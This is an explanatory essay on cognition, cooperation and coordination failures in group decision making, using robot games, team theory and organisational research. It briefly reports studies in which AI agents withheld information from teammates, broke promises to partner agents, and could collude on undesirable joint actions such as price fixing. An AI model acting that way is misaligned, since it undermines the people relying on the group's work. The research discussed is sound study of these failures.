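# Cognition, cooperation and coordination: three distinct problems of distributed decision making

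## What are the three problems, and how can they be told apart?

In distributed decision making, several agents together bring about an outcome that none of them controls alone. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Committees, armies, markets and groups of AI systems all decide in this way, and economists, organisation theorists and computer scientists study how they do it. Much of that research concerns failure, because groups often do far worse than they could, even when every member is capable.

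Such a loss can have three causes. A *cognition problem* is a loss that occurs because no member has all the information the joint decision needs, or because none can process it all in time. A *cooperation problem* is a loss that occurs because what is best for a member differs from what is best for the group. A *coordination problem* is a loss that occurs because members make choices that do not fit together as they must, although their interests and information would allow them to choose compatibly. Many writers use "coordination" more loosely, for anything that makes joint work run smoothly, but only the narrow meaning distinguishes it from the other two problems.

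James Surowiecki's popular book on group judgement, *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), names all three problems and gives examples of each. Forecasting how many printers a company will sell next quarter is a cognition problem, driving safely in heavy traffic is a coordination problem, and getting people to pay their taxes is a cooperation problem. But a single activity can involve more than one of these problems. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that drivers must settle which side of the road to use, and that each driver must then keep to that side even when crossing over to overtake would save time. The first is a coordination problem and the second is a cooperation problem. A driver who doesn't know that the bridge ahead collapsed an hour ago has a cognition problem instead.

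### Two robots and two sites

A small invented task can show each problem separately. Two rescue robots must choose between two disaster sites, left and right. Each outcome gives each robot a *payoff*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that robot. A robot's "interest" is just this number, which its program tries to maximize. The *joint payoff* is the total value of an outcome to the group, here the sum of the two robots' payoffs. In every version of the task, the best possible joint payoff is 10, the robots choose only once, and there is exactly one obstacle to reaching that payoff.

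**The hidden site.** The survivors are all at one site, which is equally likely to be the left or the right, and neither robot knows which. The robots always travel together and share the payoff equally. The correct site yields a joint payoff of 10 and the wrong one 0, so the expected joint payoff, the average over many such missions, is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. On average, the robots lose half the possible payoff even though they want the same thing and never separate.

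Economists call a group like this a *team* because all its members have the same payoff, though they may have different information. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of how organisations cope with limited attention and communication, describes team theory as the extension of one person's decision under uncertainty to several people. The two robots are an extreme case, since neither observes anything. If they had a sensor that identified the correct site 80 per cent of the time, they would follow it and earn 8 on average. A sensor that was right only half the time would leave their average at 5. Garicano and Prat note that more accurate information can never lower a team's expected payoff, because a member can always ignore it and act as before. When members' interests diverge, however, more accurate information can lower their expected payoffs.

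**The shirking option.** Both robots now know where the survivors are. Each can go there or shirk, which means staying at base and saving its battery. Their payoffs depend on both choices:

| | Robot B goes | Robot B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Robot A shirks** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes, A gets 5 by going and 6 by shirking. If B shirks, A gets 0 by going and 1 by shirking. Shirking is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Both robots therefore shirk, each gets 1, and the joint payoff falls from 10 to 2. Neither robot has made a mistake, and each knows every number in the table and can predict its partner's choice perfectly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example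 of a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by not contributing but all are worse off if none contributes than if all do.

Mutual shirking is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A robot that switched to going alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both robots would do better if both went, but that is not an equilibrium, since either could then move from 5 to 6 by shirking. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be a very poor outcome. Nash (1950) introduced the concept in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*.

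**The matching choice.** This time there are survivors at both sites, and the two sites are equally good, but a rescue takes two robots. If both robots choose the same site, the joint payoff is 10, shared equally; if they split up, it is 0. They cannot talk to each other and have no earlier missions to go by. Neither has a reason to prefer left or right, so each flips a coin. Two of the four equally likely combinations are matches, so the expected joint payoff is 5.

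Neither robot has a dominant strategy here, because the best site is whichever one its partner picks. "Both left" and "both right" are each Nash equilibria worth the full 10, and the problem is that there are two of them. If one robot flips a fair coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does. The pair of coin flips is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and the robots could go on losing half the value indefinitely without either having a reason to change.

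### What each remedy does

Consider three possible changes to the robots' situation. One is to tell them which site is right. Another is to pay each robot half of the joint payoff. The last is to give them an agreed rule, such as "always the left site" or, where the question is whether to go at all, "always go". Applied one at a time, the changes produce these joint payoffs:

| | No change | Information | Half the joint payoff each | Agreed rule |
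|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden site** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Shirking option** | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| **Matching choice** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Information completely solves the problem in the hidden-site mission. It does not prevent shirking, because the robots already know where the survivors are. Even knowing the partner's choice in advance would not help there, since a robot does better by shirking whichever choice its partner makes. In the matching task, the robots are not missing any facts about the sites, since both know that both sites are good.

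A message reading "I am going left" would solve the matching task and looks like information, but it contains nothing about the sites. It gives both robots the same expectation, as a rule agreed in advance does. So the boundary between cognition and coordination holds only if "information" means knowledge of the world the group is acting on and excludes knowledge of what the partner has picked. This distinction is easy to draw for two robots but harder in a large organisation, where a colleague's plans are among the facts that everyone else needs.

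Payment removes the incentive to shirk by changing what each robot maximises. If both go, the total is 10 and each receives 5. If only one goes, the total is 6 and each receives 3. If neither goes, each receives 1. Going now brings 5 instead of 3 when the partner goes, and 3 instead of 1 when the partner shirks, so it is the dominant strategy and the joint payoff returns to 10. The scheme turns two self-interested robots into a team, and it needs no outside money because it only divides the same totals differently. In the other two versions the robots already split everything equally, so the payment changes nothing.

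The rule "always the left site" brings the matching robots to the same place every time. It needs no enforcement, because a robot that expects its partner on the left gets 5 by going left and 0 by going right. A shared expectation that selects one of several workable joint choices is a *convention*, and conventions of this kind hold because following them is in everyone's interest. The same rule doesn't help the robots with the hidden site, who would arrive together at the wrong place half the time. The rule "always go" doesn't prevent shirking, because each robot gains 1 by breaking it. One could add a fine for breaking the rule, but the robots would then go because of the fine, which is a kind of payment, and not because of the rule.

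Research on firms supports treating motives and expectations as separate obstacles. In *Coordination, Organizational Boundaries and Fads in Business Practices*, Camerer and Knez (1996) argue from game theory that people's expectations of one another can fail to match even when nobody has an incentive to free-ride on others' contributions. They add that a management fad may help a company even if it is worth little as a guide to decisions, because it gives everyone the same idea of what the others will do. A bonus scheme would not help the matching robots, and it would not obviously give people in a company these shared expectations either.

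A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. In Surowiecki's opening example, the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at an English livestock fair in 1906. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Surowiecki concludes from cases like this that groups judge best when their members are diverse and think independently. In *Mobbed up*, a review of the book, Sunstein (2004) objects that those are conditions for solving problems of cognition only. People who want to find each other in New York do not need to be diverse or independent to pick Grand Central Station, and may do better if they are alike and follow one another. The robot example supports this objection, because independence causes the entire loss when two robots need to meet, even though it helps people estimate a weight by letting high and low errors cancel.

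### The single-change test

The table of remedies provides a test, which is to find the single change that would remove a loss if everything else stayed the same. If that change is supplying a missing fact, or adding capacity to process the facts already there, the group has a cognition problem. Two robots with complete sensor readings but no time to analyse them are in the same position as two robots with no readings, and a faster processor would help them as much as being told the relevant fact. If the change is a different division of the payoffs, the group has a cooperation problem. If an agreement alone would remove the loss, with no new fact about the world and no new payment, the group has a coordination problem.

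The test relies on a change because different problems can produce the same scores and the same behaviour. The hidden-site robots and the matching robots both average 5, so a supervisor who saw only their scores could not tell them apart. For behaviour, Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* describes a game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose B and 1 each if both choose A. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both would like to end up at B, but a player who doubts the partner may settle for the safe 1. If the payoff for choosing A against B is raised from 1 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, A becomes the dominant strategy and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, an observer may see two players choosing A and earning 1 each. A credible agreement to play B would be enough to solve the problem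 in the original game, but the players would break it in the altered one.

Tyran reserves "coordination failure" for players who are all stuck at the worse equilibrium, and prefers "miscoordination" for players whose choices don't match, as when the robots split up. Both are coordination problems by the single-change test, since an agreement removes the loss in either case.

The same caution applies to lists of symptoms. *The Firm as a Coordination System* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014), a study of 60 offshore software projects, separates failures to anticipate others' actions from failures due to conflicting incentives. It lists delays, misunderstandings and poor knowledge transfer as typical signs of the first, and shirking as a sign of the second. The distinction is sound, but a delay alone is weak evidence of which problem caused it. An engineer may deliver late because the specification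 was missing, because he was lazy, or because he and another engineer each waited for the other to begin. Under the definitions used here, poor knowledge transfer would often be a cognition problem.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports a test of this kind on groups of AI agents. The researchers gave ten copies of a language model tasks that required information held by other copies. Requesting and sending information were both free, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated either the requests or the answers. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result unaided, 95 per cent with automatic answers and 15 per cent with automatic requests, so the loss came from how the agents answered requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern: 31 per cent unaided,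 86 per cent with automatic requests and 26 per cent with automatic answers.

Yadav and colleagues call these failures of cooperation and of competence, but neither label exactly matches the definitions above. A cooperation problem in the strict sense requires a conflict between the member's payoff and the group's, whereas an agent that withheld information gained nothing by it. Competence meant skill at asking for the right pieces and submitting finished work, which an agent can lack even when it has all the information it needs. Their method still applies to the three problems, though. Both groups did badly at baseline, and it took a separate change to each half of the exchange to show where the failures lay.

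Real cases rarely involve only one of the three problems. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents share programming work, the agents failed to pass on key information, broke their promises to each other and misjudged what their partners were doing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures among agents with the same goal from conflict among agents with different goals, and adds that unequal information can contribute to either. When a group has more than one problem, a single change may recover only part of the loss, and the test must then be repeated on the remaining loss.

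## Who drew these lines, and do all fields draw them in the same place?

No single scholarly work seems to have introduced the division into cognition, cooperation and coordination problems. Surowiecki listed all three in a popular book in 2004, but the ideas are decades older. They come from separate groups of researchers, most of whom recognised only two problems. These groups also drew the boundary in different places, and many treated one problem as the hard one and assumed the rest were already solved.

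### Separate beginnings

Economists in the 1940s were debating whether a central authority could plan a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the real difficulty was using knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty, and it cannot reach a planner as statistics. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises and its users economise, although hardly any of them know why it rose.

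In Hayek's tin example, the users face a cognition problem because they don't know that tin has become scarcer. Hayek wrote that prices "coordinate" people's actions, but he was using the word in its loose sense. A higher price also gives users who care only about their own costs a reason to save tin. Prices therefore affect people's motives as well as their knowledge, though Hayek stresses knowledge in his example.

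Organisation theorists treated knowledge and motives as separate subjects. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, gave two chapters to motivation, one to conflict and one to the cognitive limits on rationality. In a 2017 postscript to *On Organizing*, an interview with Dong and Workiewicz, March recalled five faults that he and Simon had found in earlier writing on administration. On interests, the earlier writers had an incomplete picture of motivation and paid little attention to conflicts of interest inside organisations. On cognition, they neglected people's limits as processors of information and the part that cognition plays in identifying tasks and making decisions. They also neglected how organisations work out their routines. None of the five faults concerns people who share interests and information but still make choices that do not match.

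That case became a subject in its own right in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) complained that game theorists were preoccupied with conflict. Luce and Raiffa, in *Games and Decisions* (1957), had dismissed the case of identical preferences as trivial and treated such players as a single individual.

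Schelling answered with variants of a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who must each choose a railway station to get off at. In the original, Moriarty wants them to choose the same station and Holmes wants to avoid him. Schelling added a version in which both win if they choose the same station, whichever it is, and another in which both want to meet but each prefers a different station. In all three versions, each man must guess what the other expects him to do. Two partners therefore differ from a single individual, who doesn't need to guess his own choice.

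Schelling named games of fully shared interests "coordination games" and games that mix shared and conflicting interests "mixed-motive games". According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which he shared with Robert Aumann, Schelling turned attention to mixed-motive games and away from games like chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Schelling classified games by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. If all the points lie on a rising line, the players' interests coincide. If they all lie on a falling line, the players are opponents. In a mixed-motive game, some pairs of points rise and others fall. The robots with the shirking option are in a mixed-motive game: both prefer 5 each to 1 each, but they disagree about which of them should get 6 while the other gets 0. The hidden site and the matching choice produce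 the same diagram as each other, with one point at 0 each and another at 5 each, so classifying games by interests can separate cooperation problems from the other two kinds but can't distinguish cognition problems from coordination problems.

### Two tracks in economics

Economists went on to develop separate theories of motives and knowledge, which Garicano and Prat describe as two parallel tracks. On the incentive track, researchers study how to motivate agents whose aims diverge. Leonid Hurwicz and Theodore Groves did early work on this in 1973, and their successors in mechanism design and contract theory look for rules and payments that make self-interested people serve a common goal. On the cognitive track, which is less developed, researchers study how agents can coordinate when thinking and communicating take time and effort. Its oldest tool is team theory, which Jacob Marschak and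 Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. Economists somewhat neglected it after they turned to games between players with separate interests.

Researchers on each track usually assume away the problem that the other track studies. A contract theorist typically looks for the best payment scheme, taking as given each person's job and what that person can observe. A team theorist lets the information vary but assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. Garicano and Prat survey the cognitive track to bring the two together.

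Their cognitive track covers both cognition and coordination, which the three-way division separates. They write that even people with a common purpose must exchange information, fit their actions together and make joint decisions. This involves talking, writing, reading and thinking, and the effort those activities take is the single obstacle that defines the track. The hidden-site robots and the matching robots would both belong on it.

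### The complaint about incentives

Researchers who study firms also tend to work with two problems, and several of them object that economists concentrate on one. Foss remarked in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010) that many textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two fundamental problems of economic organisation, then devote 95 per cent of the space to motivation. He had earlier proposed that mainstream organisational economists start from something like the prisoner's dilemma, whereas those who explain firms by their capabilities start from a coordination game. In political science, *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), an article on international cooperation, similarly criticises the tendency to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action.

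Camerer and Knez's point about mismatched expectations inside companies is part of the same complaint. Srikanth and Puranam examined how firms prevent such mismatches. In their software projects, teams working in one place used the same broad kinds of coordination method whether members came from one firm or several. When the work was spread over distant sites, teams within a single firm relied heavily on unspoken methods, such as drawing on shared experience, that teams from different firms could not readily use. Srikanth and Puranam suggest that this difference arose because teams from different firms lacked a shared history and a common authority to enforce procedures. Only the shared history is clearly about expectations, because enforcement can also change motives.

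The most detailed version of the complaint concerns alliances, lasting partnerships between firms such as joint ventures. Some studies put their failure rate well above 50 per cent. Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012), in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, object that most researchers blame these failures on partners who pursue their own interests. Partners fail to cooperate when they contribute less than they agreed or claim more than their share. But even partners with the best intentions can leave out a crucial task or do complementary work in incompatible ways, which Gulati and colleagues call a coordination failure. The distinction affects how firms choose partners, because a firm worried about cheating will look for a partner with a good reputation, while one worried about poor coordination will look for a partner whose structure and culture fit its own.

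They use "coordination" more broadly than the narrow sense. They trace coordination failures partly to cognitive limits, such as when a manager doesn't notice that two tasks depend on each other. Pointing out the dependency might solve that, so it is a cognition problem by the single-change test. They also include rigid structures that block a plan everyone has understood and agreed to in principle, where neither a new fact nor a new agreement would help. If employees resist because they would lose from the change, the firm has a cooperation problem, but if the delay is due to the time it takes to replace equipment, the firm has none of the three problems.

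Gulati and colleagues warn that economists use "coordination failure" differently, often for cases in which people hold back resources from a joint effort. They would call those cooperation problems, the term used in research on alliances. Some of these cases are coordination problems in the narrow sense, as when the players in Tyran's game settle for the safe payoff because they doubt each other. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* adds in a note that most studies assume one of the two problems is solved or trivial, so they cannot examine how each affects the other.

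### Coordination as working together

Other writers use "coordination" for nearly everything a group does. Camerer and Knez (1996), in *Coordination in Organizations*, quote James Mooney, who in 1947 defined it as the orderly arrangement of group effort to provide unity of action. Mooney regarded every other principle of organisation as a means to that end.

In *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston (1991) deliberately give coordination a broad definition, "the act of working together". It covers cooperation and even conflict, because departments that compete for resources may still help their company make useful products. They wanted principles that apply equally to people, companies and computer networks. Incentives, cognitive capacities and communication costs can then be treated as quantities that vary between systems.

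Used this broadly, the word "coordination" no longer identifies a cause. One of Malone and Crowston's examples of poor coordination is a plane that waits for hours on a runway because the airline cannot find it a gate. The remedy depends on whether nobody knows which gates are free, a rival airline refuses to give one up, or two ground crews each expect the other to clear one.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen adopt a narrower definition from Malone and Crowston (1990), in which coordination means managing the interdependencies between activities that serve a goal. Activities are interdependent when one needs the output of another, when several share a resource, or when two must happen at related times. The definition leaves out individual aims, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen discuss under the heading of cooperation.

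Even so, some of what they call coordination is cognition. One of their cases is dividing a budget among AI agents that carry out the stages of a project, such as planning, writing and testing a program. In initial experiments, AI agents could predict what different tasks would need but could not always work out the best way to divide the budget, so researchers gave the agents' estimates to a conventional algorithm that calculated the division. This brought the results closer to those of an unlimited budget than letting an AI agent divide it, and the advantage grew as the budget shrank. Better processing removed part of the loss, which indicates a cognition problem.

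### Failures among AI agents

In their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to work together. "Miscoordination" is a failure among agents with the same objectives, and "conflict" is a failure among agents with different ones. "Collusion" is successful but undesirable joint action, as when competitors fix prices. The scheme lists information asymmetries, in which some agents know things that others do not, among seven risk factors that can lead to failure, but it has no failure mode for a lack of information.

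Hammond and colleagues list one of their own experiments as a case of both miscoordination and information asymmetry. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

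Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" more broadly than a cooperation problem. It covers any outcome among agents with partly different aims in which one agent could have done better without making the others worse off. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty want to meet but prefer different stations, and they miss each other. Agreeing on either station would have been enough, because neither man would gain by breaking the agreement. This is a coordination problem under the narrow definitions, but it also meets the definition of conflict. Hammond and colleagues do allow that miscoordination can occur when objectives overlap substantially without being identical.

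### Two problems or three?

The table shows which term in each scheme covers each of the three problems.

| Scheme | Cognition problem | Cooperation problem | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and Simon | Cognitive limits | Motivation and conflict | No separate category |
| Schelling | No separate category | Mixed-motive games | Coordination games and some mixed-motive games |
| Garicano and Prat | Cognitive track | Incentive track | Cognitive track |
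| Gulati and colleagues | A cause of coordination failure | Cooperation failure | Mainly coordination failure |
| Malone and Crowston, broad definition | Coordination | Coordination | Coordination |
| Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen | Partly coordination | Cooperation | Coordination |
| Hammond and colleagues | Information asymmetries, a risk factor | Conflict | Miscoordination, sometimes conflict |

Every scheme except Malone and Crowston's broad definition separates conflicting interests from other obstacles. The main disagreement is over whether cognition and coordination need separate names.

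The argument for separating these problems is that they have different remedies. Facts about the sites help the hidden-site robots but not the matching ones. The driving experiment partly supports this. Each specialised model had extra training in traffic rules, yet the pair did far worse because their rules were incompatible. Training each model further on its own country's rules would not have helped.

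A defender of two categories could reply that the matching robots do lack information about where the partner is going, as the driving models did. Hammond and colleagues themselves write that, at one level of abstraction, the key challenge of coordination is sharing information. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it. A practical argument for two categories is that a manager who decides who reports to whom changes both what people know and what they expect of one another, and both kinds of communication take up the same working hours.

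This reply works well for choosing a firm's channels of communication, where one cost limits everything that people tell each other, but less well for finding out why a particular group has failed. The matching robots need only one short message, or none if they already have a convention. The hidden-site robots would still average 5 however many messages they exchanged, because neither has any information to share.

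## What does a team with one goal lose when its information is scattered?

Most teams are better placed than the hidden-site robots because each member knows something useful. A salesman knows the customers and an engineer knows the product, but neither knows both. Team theory can be used to calculate what such a group loses by not combining its knowledge. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose to begin a scientific study of organisation with the team because it is a particularly simple form. Radner supplied much of the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a 1955 discussion paper published in a journal in 1962. The two economists set out the full theory in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

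### From signals to decisions

The *state*, x, covers everything uncertain that affects the result, and each possible state has a known probability. Member i observes x only through a *signal*, yᵢ = ηᵢ(x). The functions η₁ to ηₙ form the team's *information structure*, which specifies what each member observes before acting. Each member then follows a *decision rule*, δᵢ, which gives an action, aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ), for every signal the member might receive. The state and the actions determine a payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which is the same for everyone.

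An organiser chooses all the rules before anyone observes anything. The main restriction, which *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) calls "informational feasibility", is that a decision cannot depend on more information than the decision maker has. The organiser looks for the feasible rules with the highest expected payoff, and that payoff is the value of the information structure. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) compares the organiser to an engineer who programs a set of computers linked by channels of limited capacity. Motives play no part in this comparison because the computers do whatever their programs specify.

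In the hidden-site mission with the 80 per cent sensor, the state consists of the survivors' location and whether the sensor errs. The signal is "left" or "right", so there are four possible rules: follow the sensor, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. Following the sensor is best and earns the robots 8 on average, so the value of this information structure is 8. The sensor itself is worth 3, the gain over having no sensor.

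### Two managers and two prices

When members observe different things, the best rules are harder to find. Suppose two managers run branches of one company and each sets a price. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts, in pounds, by which the ideal price for each local market differs from the company's usual price. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each manager observes only the local one. The managers choose price changes a₁ and a₂. The company wants each price to suit its market, but customers dislike differences between branches, so the loss to be minimised is

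(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

where k measures how much a difference between the branches matters.

In an optimal plan, no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule, since otherwise a better plan would exist. Marschak and Radner called this condition *person-by-person optimality*. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, treat it as another name for a Nash equilibrium, in this case among players with the same payoff.

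The condition gives the best price changes. Suppose that manager 2's price change averages zero. Manager 1 has no better prediction of it than zero, so the part of the expected loss that manager 1 can affect is (a₁ − x₁)² + ka₁². This is smallest at a₁ = x₁/(1 + k). The same reasoning gives a₂ = x₂/(1 + k), which averages zero, as assumed. Each manager moves only part of the way towards the local ideal, and the expected loss is 2k/(1 + k).

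If the managers share their observations, manager 1 should choose ((1 + k)x₁ + kx₂)/(1 + 2k), and manager 2 should choose the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The expected loss falls to 2k/(1 + 2k). The value of communication is the difference between the two losses.

| Importance of matching prices, k | Loss with separate information | Loss with pooled information | Worth of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
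| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **3** | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| **9** | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

At k = 0 the managers' information is as scattered as in the other rows, but the team loses nothing because each manager can match the local market and ignore the other manager. Scattered information causes a loss only when one member's best choice depends on what another has seen. Some loss remains even after the managers pool all their information, because their markets differ and no pair of prices is ideal for both the local markets and coordination between the managers, so only the amount in the last column is a cognition problem.

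When k = 1, the loss is 1 if the managers exchange no information and 2/3 if each reports to the other. If only manager 1 reports, the loss is 5/6, so one-way reporting brings half the benefit of a full exchange.

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, note that a team generally fails to minimise its loss when each member acts on a separate best estimate of the full-information decision. At k = 1, the best price for manager 1 with full information is (2x₁ + x₂)/3. Without the other manager's news, manager 1's best estimate of that price is 2x₁/3, because x₂ averages zero. If both managers act on such estimates, their expected loss is 10/9, compared with 1 if they use x₁/2 and x₂/2. Suppose x₁ is 1.50 and x₂ is 0. With full information, manager 1 raises their price by £1 and manager 2 raises theirs by 50p to narrow the gap. Without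 manager 1's news, manager 2 changes nothing, so manager 1 should raise their price by less than £1.

### When no single change helps

The managers could find the best plan by checking one rule at a time, but this doesn't work for every team. According to Garicano and Prat, it works if the payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions. A concave payoff is like a hill with a single summit, and a differentiable one has no sharp edges. Changing one member's rule is like stepping north or south on this hill, and changing another's is like stepping east or west. If none of these steps leads upwards, no diagonal step does either, so the walker is at the top.

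A team can get stuck on a joint choice that no member can improve by switching alone, even when a better joint choice exists. Suppose two robots together score 10 if both go left, 6 if both go right and 0 if they separate. "Both right" is person-by-person optimal, because a robot that switched alone would cut the score from 6 to 0, but "both left" is better.

Even if a team's payoff has a single peak, the team may not reach it if the payoff also has a sharp ridge. Arrow analyses a team in which each manager controls one resource and every unit of output requires one unit of each resource. Output therefore equals the smallest amount that any manager delivers. Each manager knows only how much of their own resource is available, and can keep some of it for a less valuable use.

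Suppose each of two managers is equally likely to have any amount from 0 to 100 tonnes, independently of the other. A tonne of output is worth 1 and a tonne kept back is worth ¼. Arrow first uses the person-by-person condition to show that each manager should deliver everything up to some cap and keep the rest. Here, every common cap from 0 to 75 tonnes meets the condition. If one manager alone raises the cap, the extra tonnes have nothing to combine with. Lowering it alone gains ¼ for each extra tonne kept back but loses 1 whenever the partner has enough to match that tonne, which happens with a probability of at least one in four at any cap up to 75.

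Finding the best cap requires changing both managers' caps together. Raising a common cap of c by one tonne adds a tonne of output if both managers have more than c, which has probability (1 − c/100)². The increase costs ¼ for each manager who has more than c, or ½(1 − c/100) on average. The expected gain equals the expected cost at c = 50. With that cap, the team earns 35.4 on average, compared with 25 if both caps are zero and 41.7 if the managers know each other's supplies.

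A team with caps of zero therefore has two problems. Agreeing on a cap of 50 would add 10.4 without any new facts about supplies, so that loss is a coordination problem. Sharing the facts would add another 6.3, which is a cognition problem. Team theorists normally see only the cognition problem, because they assume that an organiser chooses all the rules together.

Yüksel and Saldi state the guarantee for smooth, concave payoffs for *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes, and under some further technical conditions. In a *dynamic* team, an action may also be a signal, as when a robot's tracks show the next robot where it went. The guarantee does not extend to dynamic teams in general, but it can often be recovered if anyone whose information depends on a colleague's action also knows what that colleague knew.

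### Why better information cannot hurt

Better information cannot lower a team's best expected payoff, since the members can always ignore it. This argument depends on a common payoff, because a rival might respond to a member's new information in ways that harm that member.

The team also has to use its information well. In the two-price example with k = 3, if neither manager observes anything, both should keep the usual price, and the expected loss is 2. If each manager learns their own market's conditions and sets the ideal price for that market, the two prices differ so much that the expected loss rises to 6. Each manager should instead move only a quarter of the way from the usual price towards the local ideal, which reduces the expected loss to 1.50.

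More information is also sure not to hurt a team only if it adds to what the team already has, because replacing one piece of information with another can leave the team worse off. Moeller and Krishnamachari compare fresh local readings with a complete but outdated report. At k = 1, fresh and complete information would reduce the managers' loss from 2 to 2/3, and fresh local readings alone achieve three quarters of that reduction. Suppose that, as conditions change, a reading's usefulness as a forecast shrinks steadily, to 37 per cent after a week. Moeller and Krishnamachari's formula then implies that managers who must choose should prefer their own fresh readings once the complete report is more than about a day old. At k = 3, where matching matters more, the report remains preferable for nearly three days. Managers who could have both would never be worse off for receiving the report.

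### Who should know what?

An organiser can also compare information structures and choose the better one. Groves and Radner did this for a firm in which one manager distributes a scarce resource to many enterprises. The resource manager knows the total supply, and each enterprise manager knows the local conditions of production. In one arrangement, the resource manager announces a price that reveals the supply, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would demand at that price. This single exchange was exactly as valuable as one in which the enterprises sent the resource manager everything they knew, because each enterprise's demand summarised all that the resource manager needed from it.

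Complete communication, in which every manager learns everything, was better than the simple exchange, but the share of its benefit that the exchange failed to capture fell towards zero as the number of enterprises grew. The local differences among many independent enterprises largely cancel out, so each manager can predict total demand without hearing from the others. This supports part of Hayek's case that prices reduce how much each person needs to know. Groves and Radner's results relied on quadratic production functions. In their model, the best decisions did not maximise each enterprise's profit at a common price, so the exchange differs from an ordinary market.

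Another way to economise is *management by exception*, in which people work independently and meet only when one of them notices something abnormal. Marschak and Radner worked out which signals should count as abnormal when each meeting has a fixed cost. Suppose that in the pricing example each market is normal on 96 days out of 100, and on the other four its ideal price is equally likely to be £5 higher or £5 lower. The mean and variance are still 0 and 1. If the managers meet only when one of them sees an abnormal market, they meet on about 8 per cent of days. Their average loss at k = 1 still falls from 1 to 2/3, as it would with daily meetings, because a manager who receives no call can infer that the other market is normal. These emergency meetings are therefore worthwhile if each costs less than about 4.25, compared with 1/3 for daily meetings.

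Firms also have to decide which units should be close enough to share information easily. Crémer (1980), in *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, treats this as a problem of grouping units into divisions to reduce uncertainty. In Garicano and Prat's description of the model, units supply goods to one another at uncertain costs. Units in the same division can adjust their transfers once they learn their costs, but different divisions must fix the transfers between them in advance. The best grouping minimises the variance of transfers between divisions.

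The size of a flow is therefore a poor guide to where the boundaries should go. A steelworks and a rolling mill can belong to different divisions if the steelworks sends the mill exactly 500 tonnes every day, because a fixed plan can handle the transfer. A workshop that sends an assembly line anything from 0 to 50 tonnes has a stronger reason to share a division with it. In some firms, every possible boundary cuts across an unpredictable flow, so no grouping solves the problem.

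Better communication can also change how people do their jobs. In a model by Dessein and Santos that Garicano and Prat describe, each worker adapts a main action to local conditions while other workers try to match it, and messages between them arrive with probability p. With two workers and one task each, each worker should adjust the main action by 1/(1 + k(1 − p)) of any local surprise, where k again measures the importance of matching. This fraction rises from 1/(1 + k), as in the pricing example, when no messages arrive to 1 when all of them do. In this model, firms that face a lot of local uncertainty do better with broader jobs, despite losing some gains from specialisation, because a person who handles several tasks can coordinate them without sending a message.

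According to *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998), team members should all have the same type of information if the payoff is *supermodular*, meaning that a higher action by one member increases the benefit of a higher action by another. If a higher action by one member reduces that benefit, the payoff is *submodular* and a mixture of types is better, provided that neither type is much better informed than the other.

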